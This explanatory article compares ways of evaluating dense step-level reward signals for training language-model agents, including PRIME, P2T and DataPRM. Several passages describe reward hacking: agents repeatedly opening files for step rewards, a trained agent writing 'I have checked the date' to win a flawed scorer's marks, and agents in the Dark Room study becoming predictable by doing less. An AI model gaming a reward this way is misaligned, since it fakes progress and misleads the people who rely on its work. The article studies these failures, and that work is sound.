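# Evaluating Dense Supervision Signals: Training Results versus Direct Measurement

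## What is a dense supervision signal, and how can it be evaluated?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to train language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and work as agents, which take a series of actions (such as searching, opening files and running programs) toward a goal. Often the model receives only an outcome reward, a single score at the end of the attempt that records whether the final result is right. A dense supervision signal scores the steps in between, which can be actions, lines of reasoning or individual tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). Researchers use these scores to guide learning or to guide a search among possible attempts.

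Step scores can be wrong, so users need a way to tell a good signal from a bad one. The common way is to train a model on the signal and measure how well the model performs. The other way is to check the scores directly against some standard. Both methods rely on a few concepts from reinforcement learning, which one small example can introduce.

### An agent with an invoice to send

Suppose an office agent must email the final March invoice to an accountant. There are two similar files, the final invoice and an outdated draft. The agent first searches either the invoice folder or the mailbox, then opens one of the two files. If it opens the final invoice, it sends it and succeeds. If it opens the draft, it may send the draft and fail, or it may notice the date and send the final invoice instead. The agent receives a reward only at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

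In one successful attempt, the agent searched the mailbox, opened the draft, noticed the date, swapped the files and sent the right one, for a score of 1. Opening the draft was a mistake, searching a mailbox full of old drafts made that mistake more likely, and swapping the files rescued the attempt. We can't infer any of this from the score. The difficulty of tracing a result back to the actions behind it is called the credit assignment problem. *SPA-RL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, starts from the same observation that agents struggle to tell which actions helped when the only reward comes at the end.

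Attempts can be much longer than four actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct later actions receive the same blame as that call.

### States, values and advantages

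The state s is the situation in which the agent chooses, here the search results or the file it is viewing. An action a is one choice, such as opening the draft. The policy π assigns a probability to every action in every state; for a language-model agent, the policy is the model. A rollout is one complete attempt, sampled by letting the policy act until the task ends.

What counts as a single action depends partly on convention. In reasoning tasks, Zhang's survey treats each token as an action and the prompt plus all earlier tokens as the state. In agent tasks, a whole turn is one action, and the state includes things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a file it has not opened.

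The return G is the sum of the rewards in a rollout, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a success on the third action has a return of 0.81, and a success on the fourth has a return of 0.729. Discounting therefore lowers the return of the detour through the draft even when it ends in success. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is 1 from here on, so every success has the same return.

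Three further quantities are expectations over what the policy will do next. They follow the definitions that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives:

- The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses all the actions.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

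Suppose the agent's policy picks each search half the time. The agent opens the final invoice in 80% of cases after searching the folder and in 40% after searching the mailbox. Otherwise it opens the draft, where it catches the mistake 25% of the time. We can calculate the values by working backwards from the end. Having the final invoice open has a value of 1, and having the draft open has a value of 0.25. The folder results therefore have a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and the mailbox results have a value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. The value of the start is the average of those two, 0.70, so 70% of rollouts succeed.

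| State (value) | Action | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.70) | search the folder | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| | search the mailbox | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Folder results (0.85) | open the final invoice | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.15 |
| | open the draft | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| Mailbox results (0.55) | open the final invoice | 0.40 | 1.00 | +0.45 |
| | open the draft | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
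| Draft open (0.25) | send it | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| | swap in the final invoice | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| Final invoice open (1.00) | send it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The advantages supply what the outcome reward lacks. Along the lucky rollout they read −0.15 for the mailbox, −0.30 for the draft, +0.75 for the swap and 0 for sending. Their sum is +0.30, which is exactly the return of 1 minus the 0.70 expected at the start. (The sum comes out exact because only the agent's choices are random here. In an environment with chance events of its own, luck would account for part of the difference.)

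These Q-values depend on both the action and the policy that acts after it. If a more careful agent that always checks the date takes over the task, the value of having the draft open rises from 0.25 to 1. Both searches then have a Q-value of 1, so it no longer matters which one is chosen. Anyone who uses Q-values as a standard therefore has to specify the policy they come from, which is called the reference policy.

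### How training uses advantages

Policy-gradient methods adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return J. In its simplest form the direction is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely, and the advantage sets the size and sign of that change. If two parameters control the choice of search, one step of size 1 along the exact gradient raises the probability of the folder from 0.50 to about 0.54.

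The true advantages are unknown in practice, so training has to estimate them. REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, weights every action in a rollout by the whole return. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network to predict V(s) and computes advantages from its predictions, but that network is hard to train well on sequences thousands of tokens long. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without it. It samples a group of k rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean:

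Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k

The usual version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in rollout i receives the same Aᵢ.

In a group of four rollouts, the first searches the folder, opens the final invoice and succeeds. The second searches the folder, opens the draft and sends it. The third searches the mailbox, opens the draft and succeeds by luck, and the fourth searches the mailbox and sends the draft. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 (or ±1 after dividing by the standard deviation). In the third rollout, opening the draft receives +0.5, although its true advantage is −0.30. At the first decision, the advantages of the two folder rollouts cancel, as do those of the two mailbox rollouts, so the agent learns nothing from this group about where to search.

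More rollouts fix this, since the folder does better on average. But its success rate is only 0.30 higher, so it takes about 17 rollouts through each search for the difference to reach two standard errors. Some groups also provide no training signal, because every advantage is zero when all four rollouts succeed or all four fail. At a success rate of 0.70, that happens in a quarter of the groups. A dense signal would score the mailbox lower in every rollout that used it, but only if the signal is accurate.

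### Where step scores come from

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score the intermediate steps of an attempt. Its training labels may come from people or from an automatic procedure. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes PRM800K, a dataset in which human annotators judged each step of mathematical solutions. *AgentPRM* (2025) extends PRMs from reasoning to agents.

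The automatic procedure often measures the success rate of sampled continuations, which is itself a signal. The policy finishes the task several times from an intermediate state, and the fraction of successes directly estimates that state's value. VinePPO, as Zhang describes it, uses such estimates in place of PPO's value network, while Math-Shepherd turns them into labels for training a PRM. This takes a lot of computation, because a precise estimate needs many continuations and a long rollout has many states. Ten continuations from the mailbox results would give 0.55 on average, but with a standard error of 0.16. For agents, one must also restore the environment before each continuation, which is impossible after an action such as sending an email. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* calls both human annotation and sampled estimates infeasible at scale for agents, because of long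 tasks, irreversible actions and random feedback from the environment.

Instead of training a scorer, one can prompt an existing language model with the task and the history and ask it to rate how promising the next action is from 0 to 10. This method needs no labels and works on any task that fits in a prompt, but the model's errors about the task carry over into its scores.

A language model can also write the reward as code. Given a description of the task and the environment, it produces a function that turns states into numbers, for instance one that adds 0.3 when the open file has the March date and the word "final". The function takes little compute to run and people can inspect it, but it can only use information that a program can get from the environment.

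Other signals come from the policy's own probabilities. The simplest is confidence, such as the probability the model gave to the action it took. Confidence is a poor guide in the invoice example, because the agent gives the two searches equal probability and, at the mailbox results, gives the draft 0.60 and the alternative 0.40. A log-probability ratio between two models can be more informative. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* derives an implicit advantage for each step from the ratio between the model after reinforcement learning and the model that served as its anchor during that training. The reasoning is that training has already raised the probability of actions that lead to reward.

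Self-distillation also compares probabilities, but both come from the same model. Usually, the model processes the attempt once as it was and once with extra information, such as a correct solution or an account of what went wrong. Each action's score is how much the extra information raises its log-probability. If a warning about old drafts in the mailbox raised the agent's probability of choosing the folder from 0.5 to 0.8, the folder would score ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ +0.47 and the mailbox ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92.

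Embedding similarity measures how near the agent is to its goal. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and similar things have similar lists. MineCLIP, which Murphy describes, scores an agent in the video game Minecraft by comparing the embedding of a written goal with the average embedding of the latest video frames. But getting nearer to the goal in this sense may not be progress. In *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, Shuyuan Zhang (2025) makes this point about plain geometric distance, which is misleading when no straight path leads from the current state to the goal. Similarly, the draft invoice is the wrong file even though its text is nearly identical to the final version.

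The families overlap, and their outputs are in different units. One signal is an estimated probability of success, another is a score out of ten, and another is a log-ratio with no natural zero. A score of 0.3 from one family can't be compared directly with a score of 0.3 from another, which is one reason to compare signals by how they rank actions.

### Adding a signal without changing the goal

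A poor step score can harm training. If an agent receives 0.1 each time it opens a file, its best plan is to open and close files repeatedly. Raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) collects older cases of the same kind. In one, a simulated bicycle rider rewarded for moving toward a goal rode in small circles and never reached it.

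Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that rules such loops out. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s' the term

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

For a rollout of three actions, the discounted sum of the added terms is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

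Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to its two end terms. If the potential is zero once the task is over, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not control where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant and the best policy stays the best.

In the example, let Φ be 0.2 at the start, 0.6 at the folder results, 0.4 at the mailbox results, 0.5 with the draft open, 0.9 with the final invoice open, and 0 at the end. The direct route through the folder collects +0.4, +0.3 and −0.9. The lucky route through the mailbox collects +0.2, +0.1, +0.4 and −0.9. Both routes total −0.2. An agent that opened and closed a file would gain and then lose the same amount. At the start, the Q-value of folder falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and that of mailbox from 0.55 to 0.35, so the folder still leads by 0.30.

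The condition about the end of the task, which Forbes and colleagues trace to 2017 work by Grześ, is easy to overlook. Without it, the term γ³Φ(s₃) remains, and that term depends on what the agent did. For example, if "draft sent" has a potential of 2 and "final invoice sent" has a potential of 0.5, failure scores higher than success, with a total of 1.8 against 1.3.

The theorem holds for any potential, even a bad one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this explicitly and adds that the potential may even change during training. The theorem therefore guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning. With unlimited training, an excellent potential and a worthless one would lead to equally good policies, though one may get there much sooner. Ng and colleagues proposed using the best policy's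 value function as the potential, and the invoice example shows why values work well. If Φ is the current policy's V(s), the shaped reward for each action is exactly its advantage from the table: −0.15 for the mailbox and +0.75 for the swap.

Training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. *TACO* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, does not claim an end-to-end guarantee for its shaped signal after GRPO normalises it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that a potential-based reward collapsed the policy under GRPO.

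### Two ways to judge a signal

Downstream evaluation measures a signal by the performance of a model trained with it. It requires the signal, a starting model, a set of training tasks, a training algorithm and a choice of signal delivery, which is how the scores enter training (for example, as a reward or as a filter on the data). The result is the trained model's score on a benchmark, usually reported alongside the score of a model trained on the outcome reward alone. For the invoice agent, the success rate might be 0.90 with the signal and 0.84 without it.

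Direct evaluation compares a signal's scores with a standard, without training a policy on the signal. It requires a set of state-action pairs, the signal's score for each pair, and the standard, which may be human labels or the Q-values of a reference policy. The result is a measure of agreement, such as a rank correlation or the share of decisions in which the signal ranks the better action first. The table above would serve as a standard, with four states in which the agent has a real choice.

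In *QVal*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring signals directly. They say that training runs are expensive, that benchmark scores depend on both the quality of the signal and the engineering of the training, and that signals from different families need such different setups that their results are not comparable. They instead test whether a signal is Q-aligned, meaning that it orders actions as the Q-values of a strong reference policy do, and apply this test to 21 methods from seven families. *SignalBench*, a closely related testbed, correlates signals with value labels from a reference policy.

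Signals can also be used without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N attempts and keeps the one that the signal scores highest. With four invoice attempts and a perfect signal, the success rate would rise from 0.70 to 0.99 if the agent could hold back the email until an attempt was chosen.

The two kinds of evaluation can disagree even in a task this small. For example, two prompted judges might both correctly prefer searching the folder to searching the mailbox, and both wrongly prefer sending an open draft to swapping it, perhaps because sending looks like finishing the job. The first judge also wrongly prefers the draft in the mailbox results, while the second wrongly prefers it in the folder results. Each judge is right in two of the four decisions, so a direct evaluation that counts all decisions equally gives them the same score. An agent trained on the first judge until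 it always takes the action that judge prefers will search the folder, open the final invoice and succeed every time, because it never reaches the states where the judge is wrong. An agent trained the same way on the second judge will search the folder, open the draft, send it and fail every time.

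## What does training a model on a signal reveal about the signal?

Downstream evaluation is usually a controlled comparison. Researchers train two copies of one base model on the same tasks with the same algorithm, one with the outcome reward alone and the other with the dense signal added. After the same number of training steps, they test both on the same benchmarks and attribute the difference in scores to the signal. How much of that difference is due to the signal depends on what else differed between the two runs.

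### Three comparisons

PRIME, the method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, trains a second language model alongside the policy to act as a PRM. Nobody labels the steps. The second model learns only whether whole answers are right, and a reward for each token follows from its probabilities:

r(token) = β · log( p_PRM(token) / p_ref(token) )

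Here p_ref is the probability under a fixed copy of the starting model. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a token with twice the probability under the PRM as under the reference model gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035.

Both arms started from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model with some fine-tuning on mathematics and code. Both used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group. The PRIME arm matched the baseline's outcome reward on training problems in 40% of the steps, which is the basis for the claimed 2.5-fold sample efficiency, and its final reward on those problems was 6.9% higher. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven test benchmarks and the baseline averaged 36.9.

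The abstract's larger figure, a 15.1% average improvement, compares PRIME after 592 steps with the model before any reinforcement learning. Outcome reward alone had already added 8.1 points by step 240, and PRIME scored 4.1 points higher than that at the same step.

The arms shared a starting model, an algorithm and a number of steps, so none of these can explain the 4.1-point lead. Extra time per step also explains little of it. A PRIME step took 680 seconds against 531 for the baseline, which reduces the 2.5-fold saving in steps to about twofold in hours. The lead also persisted with longer training (3.7% at 800 steps) and larger groups (4.4% with 16 rollouts per prompt instead of 4).

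But PRIME adds its token returns to the outcome advantages, which changes both the size and the content of the updates. The comparison can't separate these two effects, but one with a placebo signal could. Some individual scores are also noisy. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Both arms scored 20.0 on it at step 240, and PRIME's scores at successive checkpoints were 20.0, 13.3, 20.0, 16.7 and 26.7.

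Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, ran the comparison on more models. Their method, P2T (Process-to-Token), starts from an existing PRM and estimates how much the PRM's score for a step would change if a blank token replaced each token in turn. It then gives the influential tokens a bonus:

token reward = R · (1 + 0.5w)

R is the PRM's score for the step and w is the token's share of the total influence within that step. P2T adds this reward to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Wu and colleagues trained each model with and without P2T under identical settings, and it did better in all 40 pairs of model and benchmark. Average gains on the text-only models ranged from 2.5 to 9.4 points.

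This is good evidence that the gain does not depend on one model family, since the models include both Qwen and Llama. However, the 40 pairs are not independent, because they come from only five models, one of which Wu and colleagues tested in two modes. If P2T had no effect and each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, all five would improve about 3% of the time. That is unlikely, but far more likely than 40 independent improvements would be.

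In an ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO alone averaged 48.0. Giving every token the plain score of its step raised the average to 50.6, and adding the bonus for influential tokens raised it to 53.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from assigning credit within steps, and that access to a PRM can't account for all of it.

The small size of the bonus gives some reason for caution. The shares w add up to 1 within a step, so in a step of 100 tokens the average token's reward rises by only 0.5%. Either a few heavily weighted tokens account for nearly all of the 3.2 points, or some of those points come from variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each test problem, which makes the test scores more precise but does not reduce variation between runs.

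The overall gain could also come from training on groups that GRPO alone can't use. A model trained with GRPO alone learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all fail, and if it solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 66% of groups. P2T's reward is still nonzero in those groups, so training continues. Wu and colleagues saw especially large gains where GRPO alone had stalled and attribute them to finer credit assignment, but a signal that only kept these groups in use could produce the same pattern.

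In the third case, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces DataPRM, a PRM for agents that analyse data by writing and running code. DataPRM can run its own code to check a step. It scores a step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it contains a mistake that the agent can still correct, and 0 if it is irrecoverably wrong. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either the outcome reward alone or an equal mix of outcome reward and average step score. The model trained on the mix scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two data-analysis benchmarks, and beat the outcome-only model on both.

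The outcome-only arm also lost entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over different actions. After 200 steps, its entropy had fallen to about 0.12 and its reward had stopped rising. In the mixed arm, entropy stayed near 0.18 and reward kept rising. A policy with very low entropy produces nearly identical rollouts, which leaves GRPO little to compare. The plateau makes it unlikely that the outcome-only arm just needed a few more steps. But DataPRM may have helped either by teaching the agent which steps were good or by keeping its behaviour varied, which an entropy bonus might also do with less compute. Adding such a bonus to an outcome-only arm would help distinguish these two explanations.

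The results of training with DataPRM also can't be explained by the agent getting direct information about which step deserved credit. Qiu and colleagues average the step scores into a single number per rollout before the policy learns from them, so every action in a rollout receives the same advantage. The averaged scores do rank rollouts more finely than outcome reward alone. Suppose four rollouts all fail and their average step scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Outcome reward alone gives four zeros and no update. The mixed rewards are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

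### The case for judging signals by training

Developers build most of these signals to train policies, so the policy's performance is the result they care about. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate PRMs by their effect on downstream policy learning. A signal that agrees closely with human labels but trains a poor agent is not useful as a training signal. Comparing trained policies also captures the combined effect of all of a signal's properties, including problems that nobody thought to test for.

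Training can also make a signal's mistakes more common. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives full marks to any step in which the invoice agent writes "I have checked the date", and the untrained agent writes this in 1% of its steps. In a test set sampled from that agent, the flaw affects 1% of scores. Training rewards the sentence every time it appears, so the agent may learn to write it at every step, and the flaw would then affect every score. The error rate measured on the test set, though accurate for the untrained agent, would be a poor estimate for the trained one.

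The way training uses a process reward model's scores can amplify the effect of errors in those scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the reasoning behind a method called PURE. The usual approach values a step by summing the rewards that follow it. If the reward model is imperfect, its errors accumulate in the sum, and the model being trained can exploit steps that were wrongly given high scores.

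Cui and colleagues observed a related failure when they compared PRMs that kept learning during the run with a fixed one trained beforehand on 500,000 additional examples. They regularly measured how often each PRM scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The fixed PRM's accuracy started high but fell as the policy changed. The best training result came from a PRM that began as a plain copy of the starting model. It gave every token a reward of zero at first, so it would have looked useless in a direct test before training.

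This is a strong argument against judging a signal only once, on a fixed test set, but a weaker one against direct evaluation in general. Cui and colleagues detected the decline by measuring accuracy directly and repeating the measurement on fresh rollouts.

A training comparison can also miss a signal's weaknesses on tasks it doesn't include. Wu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with three PRMs, and ReasonFlux-PRM-7B produced the best one. Qiu and colleagues used the same PRM for best-of-N selection on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. Its accuracy fell from 29.11% with 4 candidates to 23.56% with 16, where it was the lowest of the ten selection methods they tested. Over the same range, the accuracy of majority voting rose from 34.66% to 38.00%.

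### Why a controlled comparison holds only for its own pipeline

The benchmark score P of a trained model depends on at least six things:

P = f(S, D, O, M, X, ε)

The score from a training run can be written as P = f(S, D, O, M, X, ε), where S is the signal, D its delivery, O the optimiser (the training algorithm and its settings), M the base model, X the data and ε the random seed. Each run gives one value of P for one combination of the six. Many functions f fit the same observations, and the contribution of S to the score differs between them. Economists and statisticians call this kind of difficulty an identification problem.

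Researchers can keep O, M and X the same in both arms and average out ε over many seeds, but delivery is harder to hold fixed. The outcome-only arm has no step scores to deliver, so adding a signal also means adding a delivery method, and the measured gain is the combined effect of both.

If the six inputs simply added up, this would matter little when comparing two signals. Switching from one signal to the other would change the score by the same amount in every pipeline, and one careful experiment would settle which was better. The inputs can interact, though, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has two signals for the invoice agent. A prompted judge rates actions from 0 to 10 and ranks 95% of action pairs correctly. A small classifier outputs a probability of success from 0 to 1 and ranks 80% correctly. One pipeline rescales the step scores to a common range before adding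 them to the outcome reward, and the other adds them raw. Outcome reward alone gives a success rate of 0.84 in either pipeline. With the signals, the agent's success rates are:

| Signal | Pipeline with rescaled scores | Pipeline with raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (0 to 10) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Classifier (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.87 |

With rescaling, the judge leads by 0.04 because its rankings are better. Without rescaling, its scores far outweigh the outcome reward, which is at most 1, so the agent learns to raise the judge's scores even where the judge is wrong. The classifier then leads by 0.07, and the judge does worse than no signal.

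A team with only the raw pipeline could run a well-controlled experiment, using the same model, data and optimiser in every arm and a hundred seeds, and conclude with high confidence that the classifier is the better signal. That would be correct for the raw pipeline. More seeds would make the result more precise but would not reveal that the order reverses elsewhere.

Averaging over pipelines isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose each pipeline's weight. Here the judge has the better average only if the rescaling pipeline gets more than 64% of the weight.

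Real results show at least the milder form of this. Cui and colleagues added PRIME to four algorithms and trained each for 240 steps. The average benchmark score rose by 4.1 points with RLOO, 3.6 with PPO, 1.8 with REINFORCE and 1.7 with GRPO. The gain is positive every time, which supports their claim that PRIME is a general add-on, but its size more than doubles from the smallest to the largest. A competing signal that added exactly 3 points everywhere would lose to PRIME under RLOO and PPO and beat it under REINFORCE and GRPO. (Some of the spread may be noise between runs.)

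### How the objection developed

The objection to judging a signal by training on it predates dense signals for language models. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) raised it about reward functions learned from human data. The usual way to evaluate these, which the paper calls the "rollout method", is to train a policy on the learned reward and then look at what the policy does. If the policy behaves badly, the reward may be wrong, or the algorithm may have failed to optimise a good reward. Because of the second possibility, the method produces false negatives, where a good reward is judged to be bad.

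The rollout method also produces false positives. In their example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes to A and looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. The method tests a reward only where the trained policy goes, so errors elsewhere in the ranking can go unnoticed. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance between reward functions that requires no training.

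Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to language models in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback when they can't write down the true reward, so they usually have nothing to compare a reward model with directly. They evaluate it through a trained policy instead, and the result then depends on an expensive and noisy optimisation process. Casper and colleagues note that the algorithm, network architecture, amount of compute and other settings might change the result, and that nobody had established which of these matter most. They add that human approval is often both the training signal and the test, so the two can fail together. This concern applies less to PRIME and P2T, whose benchmarks mostly check answers against known solutions or run tests on code.

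*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that the standard approach conflates the quality of a reward model with the effectiveness of the training. A good reward model can look poor because of unstable optimisation or badly chosen settings, and a flawed one can look strong because the agent exploits its errors. The claim about flawed models needs qualifying, because exploitation inflates the reward that the agent receives but inflates a benchmark score only if the benchmark shares the flaw. The paper proposes a metric, PPAC, that avoids training on the candidate reward.

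They also object to the amount of compute required, since every candidate reward needs its own training run. Based on the timings that Cui and colleagues report, a 240-step PRIME run at 680 seconds per step on eight GPUs takes about 45 hours, or 363 GPU-hours. Testing 21 signals, the number in QVal, with four optimisers would take 84 runs and about 30,000 GPU-hours if each run used the same amount of compute. One eight-GPU machine would need more than five months to do this for a single base model, dataset and seed.

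Training time also differs between signals, which complicates what counts as a fair comparison. When Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with VinePPO on a small model, PRIME reached 18.8% accuracy after 96 steps and VinePPO reached 18.4%, but PRIME took 1.22 hours and VinePPO took 13.94. The methods therefore look nearly equivalent when matched by steps, but PRIME has a large advantage when matched by time.

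More money would not fix the last difficulty, which is that many signals can't share one pipeline. P2T needs an existing PRM through which it can compute gradients. DataPRM needs an environment in which it can run code. PRIME needs to keep training its scorer during the run, and *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes it as applicable only to tasks with binary outcome rewards. (The restriction may be looser than that, because Cui and colleagues also trained it on coding tasks whose reward was the fraction of tests passed.)

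A researcher can compare such signals in a common pipeline, but the choice of pipeline favours some of them. Freezing every scorer, for instance, removes the updating that Cui and colleagues found essential to PRIME. The alternative is to run each method in its preferred setup and compare the complete packages. Wu and colleagues did something close to this when they trained several methods from Eurus-2-7B-SFT on the same data. GRPO alone averaged 33.5, PRIME 36.0 and P2T 40.7. But P2T used a PRM that others had already trained to judge reasoning steps, while PRIME had to learn its scores during the run from outcome labels alone. The 4.7-point gap between P2T and PRIME can help a developer who already has a suitable PRM decide which package to try, but it doesn't separate the effect of P2T's way of scoring tokens from that of the PRM it started with.

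## Which training choices change the result when the signal stays the same?

One way to measure how much a pipeline influences a result is to keep the signal fixed, change one other training choice and train again. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, independent researcher Yu Wang's study of more than 70 training runs, does this with a signal that rewards an agent for predicting what it will see next.

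At every step, the agent writes a prediction of where it will be, whether it will see any objects and what state a container will be in. A program compares this prediction with the next observation and returns a score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for the step is 0.1 times the change in Φ since the previous step. Most runs use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where the agent has 50 steps and receives 10 for success and 0 for failure.

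When Yu Wang added the signal to standard GRPO training, success fell to zero in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, after 30, 85 and 65 training steps respectively. This happened even though the signal's rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, and so add up to at most 0.1 over a whole rollout. The theorem that such shaping preserves the best policy doesn't apply here, because the potential Φ depends on the agent's own predictions and not only on the state. The agents had learned to make their own future easy to predict. One collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action. The paper's title refers to the philosophical puzzle of why a creature that tries to minimise surprise does not retreat to a dark room and stay there.

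### How a small reward became a large one

The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose every rollout in a group fails. Let C be the task reward they all receive, sᵢ the total change in Φ over rollout i, and λ the weight on the signal. Then

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ

Rᵢ − mean(R) = λ(sᵢ − mean(s))

std(R) = λ · std(s)

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − mean(s)) / (λ · std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

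The weight λ is in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. If the four values of s are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 and λ is 0.1, the rewards differ from their mean by +0.04, 0, 0 and −0.04. Their standard deviation is 0.028, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If λ is 0.001, the differences and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so the advantages are the same.

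The signal hardly matters in a group where one rollout succeeds. One reward of 10 and three of 0 have a standard deviation of 4.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, while a difference of 0.04 in the shaping reward changes an advantage by less than 0.01. When every rollout fails, however, the signal determines the advantages. As the agent becomes more predictable, it succeeds less often, so more groups fail completely, which increases the pressure to be predictable.

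The cancellation has limits. GRPO adds a small constant to the standard deviation (10⁻⁶ in these runs), so the shaping rewards would lose their effect if their weight, λ, were extremely small. The agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action, and if these penalties vary much more than the shaping rewards, they determine the advantages instead. Within those limits, lowering λ should have no effect. Yu Wang tested this with λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, respectively, and final success was 1%, 0% and 1%.

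Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 1.0% to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for standard GRPO without the signal. The change has to come before a run collapses. When Yu Wang made it afterwards, success stayed at zero for the next 50 steps.

The rescued agent did no better than one trained without the signal under the same normalisation, which reached 52.6%. A larger test on 140 games makes the point more clearly. The final models scored 42.9% with standard GRPO and no signal, 52.9% with the signal and no division, and 57.9% with neither the signal nor the division. A paper that reported only the first two numbers could claim a 10-point gain for the signal, although changing the normalisation alone gave 15 points. (The two arms without division have one seed each.)

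The choice of algorithm mattered in the same way. GiGPO, which forms additional groups of individual steps but still divides by a group's standard deviation, ended at 0%. Three algorithms without that division did not fall to zero. PPO finished at 37.5%, RLOO at 40.6% (against 44.8% without the signal) and REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch, at 48.4% (against 55.2%). Each number comes from a single run, so the small deficits may be noise, but noise of that size can't explain the gap between these results and zero. Testing the signal only with GRPO would therefore suggest that it ruins training, even though it appears to have little effect with RLOO.

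GRPO can work with a dense signal. Qiu and colleagues used it with DataPRM, and their model improved. One likely reason for the difference is how the two signals rank failed attempts. If a signal ranks the attempt that made the most progress first, amplifying it helps the model learn from groups that would otherwise teach it nothing. Predictability is a poor measure of progress, and an agent can always increase it by doing less. When Yu Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence, success fell to 23.4% but the agent never collapsed.

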